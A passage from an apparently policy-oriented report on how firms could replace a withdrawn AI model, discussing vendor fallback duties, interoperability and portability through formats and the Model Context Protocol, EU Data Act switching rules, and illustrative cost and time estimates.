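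The duty would cost least if it fell partly on software vendors. In the earlier example, forty hospitals would each lose €50,000 a day for 60 days. Suppose a fallback would cut the interruption to two days, and the chance of a withdrawal is 2% a year. The fallback would then save each hospital an average of €58,000 a year, or €2.3 million for all forty. If every hospital maintained its own fallback for €100,000 a year, they would spend €4 million in total. If they instead shared five vendors that each spent €200,000 a year, and each hospital spent €20,000 on local checks, the total would fall to €1.8 million. These figures are invented and leave out harm to patients, but they illustrate that whether a duty is worthwhile can depend on who must prepare.

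A sensible law would require vendors that serve critical functions to keep a tested second model, and require their customers to have a plan for reduced service. The law should specify the result, such as restoring the sorting of urgent scans within two days without the main developer, and accept a manual process that achieves it. Financial firms in the EU already need exit plans for their important technology services, so they could extend those plans instead of writing new ones.

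Such a law would have drawbacks beyond the testing itself. Sending real requests to a second provider gives another company access to sensitive data, and small vendors that could not afford the tests might leave the market. The authority would also have to add up the fallbacks that firms had named and make sure the rival providers reserved enough capacity for critical users, as in the plan for a dangerous model described earlier. Until an emergency, the rivals could use that capacity for interruptible work.

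## Interoperability and portability requirements

Interoperability and portability requirements could make a model easier to replace for every firm that depends on it, whereas a fallback model protects only the firm that prepares it. Interoperability means software built for one model can work with another through shared interfaces. Portability means a firm can move its prompts, data, agents and customised versions of the model to another provider. The EU already requires some of both from cloud companies, and its rules may well apply to companies that sell access to AI models.

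### What ties software to a model

Software has to send each request in a format that the provider's servers accept. OpenAI's chat format has become a rough standard because other companies copied it. Google and DeepSeek accept requests in that format, as do many programs for running open-weight models. Anthropic has its own format but offers a translation layer. The copies are often incomplete, so newer features may work only in OpenAI's version.

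An agent also needs connections to other software. Connecting each of five models separately to each of 20 tools would take 100 connections, but a common protocol reduces that to 25, one for each model and one for each tool. Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. A small program called an MCP server lists what a tool can do and what inputs it needs. The firm's application passes that list to the model, sends the model's requests to the server and returns the results.

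Anthropic no longer controls MCP alone. In December 2025 it contributed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation, which is a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The new foundation's top-tier members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced another 97 members and named David Nalley as chair of its governing board. Developers outside the founding group also use the protocol. For example, the terms of Mistral AI, a French developer, let customers connect MCP servers to its products.

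The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how models connect to tools, but not how well they use them. With the same tools, one model may check an order before offering a refund while another skips the check. Tools that a provider runs itself, such as its own web search, may not transfer to another provider's model.

Conversation histories and uploaded documents are easy to move if the firm stores them itself. If the provider stores them, the firm may be unable to retrieve them even if it owns them. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, business customers keep all rights to what they submit and own the answers, but Belo could not access its histories while its Anthropic account was suspended. Providers also have no common format for these records. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Mistral now specifies which customer data customers can take with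 them when they leave and which data Mistral keeps.

Customised versions are the hardest to transfer, because the firm has to repeat the training on the new model. Contracts may also limit which of its old training examples it can reuse. An older version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers, with some exceptions, from using its models' answers to develop competing models. A firm whose training examples include such answers would have to check whether it could use them to train another developer's model.

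No standard governs a model's behaviour, such as how literally it follows instructions or when it refuses a request. Tursio stayed with the same developer when it changed models, but still had to rewrite its prompts because the models behaved differently.

### Moving a customer-service agent

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent to answer questions, look up orders, book deliveries and approve refunds of up to €50. The agent runs on a hosted model that the shop has fine-tuned on its own past replies, and the model's developer stores the conversations. An authority then withdraws the model, and the shop moves to another developer. The times below are invented.

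| Layer | What the shop has to do | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Request format | Send requests through a gateway and fix the settings that the new model rejects | 2 |
| Tool connections | Reconnect the order and delivery systems through MCP; rewrite the refund tool, which used the old developer's own system | 4 |
| Stored data and histories | Export the conversations and convert them | 6 |
| Customised version | Train the new model on the old examples | 8 |
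| Behaviour | Rewrite the prompts and test the agent on real cases | 20 |
| **Total** | | **40** |

The new model can answer questions by the end of the second day and look up orders by the sixth, but it has no record that the shop promised a customer a new table leg last week. Once the shop has imported the histories, the agent seems finished until testing shows that it approves refunds for damaged furniture without asking for a photograph. The old model had learned from the shop's examples to ask for one.

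Kim found that prompt-only applications needed only small repairs, which suggests that the request format is usually a minor obstacle. Kim's data do not show how long the testing took, so the largest figure in the table is the least certain.

### Switching rules in the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act gives customers of "data processing services", mainly cloud services, a right to switch providers. The rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Customers can move to another provider's service of the same type or to their own computers, or use several providers at once, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. A move has four main steps:

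1. The customer gives notice. The contract cannot require more than two months.
2. The customer moves during a transition period of up to 30 days, which the old provider can extend to as much as seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The provider must keep the service running and help with the move, as CMS's *Data Act and Cloud Service Providers (Part 2)* explains.
3. The customer exports its data and other digital assets. It has at least another 30 days after the transition to retrieve its data.
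4. The provider may charge no more than the switching costs it incurs. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching at all.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU Data Act lets customers end even fixed-term contracts early. Mondaq's *The EU Data Act* says it does. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* calls this unsettled, because the Act might only entitle customers to have their data transferred.

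The technical duties depend on the type of service. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU Data Act*, a company that rents out basic computing infrastructure must take all reasonable measures to help customers achieve "functional equivalence" on the new service. The Act defines this as a materially comparable outcome from the same input, for features the two services share. For an AI model, this would be a standard for how the replacement behaves. However, providers of more finished services, presumably including hosted models, mainly have to offer open interfaces and let customers export data in a common machine-readable format. They must also keep an online register of their data formats.

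These rights do not include advance notice of a revocation, and customers could not use the old model while they switched after an emergency shutdown. The Act could still help by requiring providers to publish their formats and build export tools beforehand. An authority could also order a developer to stop running a model but keep its customers' stored data available.

### Whether the Data Act covers hosted models

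The EU Data Act defines a data processing service partly as access to a "shared pool of configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources". Gauci argues in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that a model sold to businesses through a metered API fits this description, because the customer is in substance buying computing power. He considers the case stronger for cloud platforms that host models, such as Amazon Bedrock.

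The European Commission's guidance excludes a music streaming service because its customers pay for music, not configurable computing resources. Gauci thinks consumer chatbots probably fall outside the Act for the same reason. A developer could make a similar argument about its API, since customers do not configure the computers behind it and arguably pay for answers. Gauci's reading seems more persuasive for business customers, who can increase their use at will and often deploy their own fine-tuned versions. But the guidance is not binding, and EU courts may have to decide.

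Switching rights may also differ along the supply chain. A software vendor might have them against the model's developer, while an insurer that buys the vendor's letter-writing tool has none against the vendor. Gauci suggests that a specialised product resembles music streaming if its customers receive finished drafts and cannot control any computing resources. The Act also exempts services built mostly for one customer from some switching duties.

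Mistral already includes the Act's switching rights in its terms. ConductAtlas reports that until 12 January 2027, Mistral may charge commercial customers in the EU €1,000 plus €180 an hour for help with switching, or €4,600 for twenty hours. The rights cover only agreements made since the rules took effect. Mistral's terms do not show whether the Act covers every model API, because Mistral may have included the rights out of caution and also sells other hosted infrastructure.

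### Proposed changes to the Data Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the switching rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The changes would exempt some contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025 from most switching duties. The exemptions would cover services largely adapted to one customer and many services from smaller companies, but providers would still have to end their switching charges.

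Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that a June text from the Council, which represents the member states, would also allow proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. Two parliamentary committees proposed deleting the exemptions, partly because providers might relabel standard products as custom-made.

The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament was not expected to settle its own position until early 2027. The package was still a proposal when Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) described it on 10 November, and no amendment to the switching rules appears to have taken effect since.

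The exemptions would probably make little difference to AI models. Many contracts for current models date from after September 2025, and the largest developers are too big to benefit from the exemption for smaller companies. Early-termination penalties could matter more, because they might discourage a firm from leaving a developer that was under investigation. The Council also left the disputed definition of a data processing service unchanged, as Greenberg Traurig points out.

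### The case for a requirement

A common standard would shorten substitution time for thousands of firms at once. Each firm can buy a gateway or write its own translation software, but cannot make developers adopt the same formats. A developer that made leaving easier would risk losing customers while its rivals could keep theirs locked in, whereas a legal requirement would apply to all developers together.

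OpenAI's chat format and MCP show that companies sometimes create standards without a law. A new developer can win the leader's customers more easily if it copies the leader's format, and tool makers prefer to write one connection instead of several. But the company that stores a customer's histories has little commercial reason to make them easy to take elsewhere. A legal requirement would therefore probably be most useful for stored data.

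Companies could also abandon a voluntary standard. A dominant developer might add features that worked only in its own format, and customers who used them would gradually find it harder to switch to another developer. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to keep documenting their interfaces and to let other companies copy them.

### Costs, frozen designs and security

An interoperability or portability requirement would cost developers money to implement and maintain, and would burden small developers relatively more. A draft opinion from the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2026) recognises this problem in cloud services, but warns that broad exemptions could weaken portability rights and create fragmented rules. If small AI developers were exempt, the requirement could fail to cover a model that hospitals depend on.

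A law that prescribed one format could also prevent improvements. Early chat formats were designed for exchanging text, but agents now carry out long tasks with many tools. MCP is still changing, and in January 2026 it gained its first official extension, which lets tools display interactive screens inside an application, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A legislature could not revise a technical standard that quickly. It would do better to require documented interfaces and complete exports, and leave the details to a standards body. The biggest developers would still have considerable influence over those details, since several are top-tier members of the foundation that oversees MCP.

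Common interfaces also give attackers a common target. A flaw in widely used MCP software could expose firms that use different models, and a malicious tool could send harmful instructions to any of them. The damage could be serious because agents can change data as well as read it. Mistral's terms, as ConductAtlas describes them, now authorise it to modify and delete data in connected services when carrying out users' requests. An authority or a security team might have to disable a faulty connection everywhere, including on the fallback models. Better export tools carry a similar risk, because an intruder could use them to copy an account's entire history.

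These objections are stronger against a single compulsory design than against a duty to document interfaces and export data. The main limit of such a requirement, which the objections do not address, is that a new model can accept every request in the old format and still handle some of them badly.

### Evidence from phone numbers and cloud services

Rules that let people keep their phone number when they change company offer an earlier test of portability. *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) compared countries over time and found that customers switched more often and prices were lower where operators had to transfer a number within five days. It found no significant effect where transfers could take longer. Portability therefore seems to have mattered only when transfers were quick. The phone case makes portability look more effective than it would be for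 AI models, because calls work in much the same way on any network.

Cloud services are a closer comparison, but the evidence on them is thinner. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud provider each year. This figure does not measure the effect of the Data Act, which does not apply in Britain. No published study appears to show whether EU customers have switched more often since September 2025, and the Act's ban on switching charges has not yet begun. Switching rates are also a poor guide to how quickly customers could move if they had to, because satisfied customers may stay even if they could leave within a week.

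### How much time a rule could save

An interoperability or portability requirement could cover the request format, the tool connections and the stored data. In the furniture shop example, suppose it cut the work on the request format from two days to one, on the tool connections from four to two, and on the stored data from six to two. It would not reduce the eight days of retraining or the 20 days of work on behaviour. Substitution would still take 33 days, more than four-fifths of the original 40.

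The saving would be smaller if one team retrained the model while another reconnected the software. Retraining would finish last, so the move would take 32 days without the requirement and 28 with it. But exported conversations could provide real cases for testing the new model, which might shorten the longest stage.

If every firm in the earlier $2 billion example saved the same share of its time as the shop in the first calculation, withdrawing the model would cost $1.65 billion. An authority that expected $500 million of harm would still leave the model in service. The requirement would change that decision only if the expected harm were between $1.65 billion and $2 billion. Above $2 billion, the authority would withdraw the model with or without the requirement, but the requirement would save firms $350 million.

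Firms with critical functions might save the smallest share of their losses. Suppose clinical tests and approval take 55 of the 60 days that each of the forty hospitals needs to replace its scan-sorting model. A law that eliminated all the other work would save each hospital only five days, and the hospitals' total loss would fall from €120 million to €110 million.
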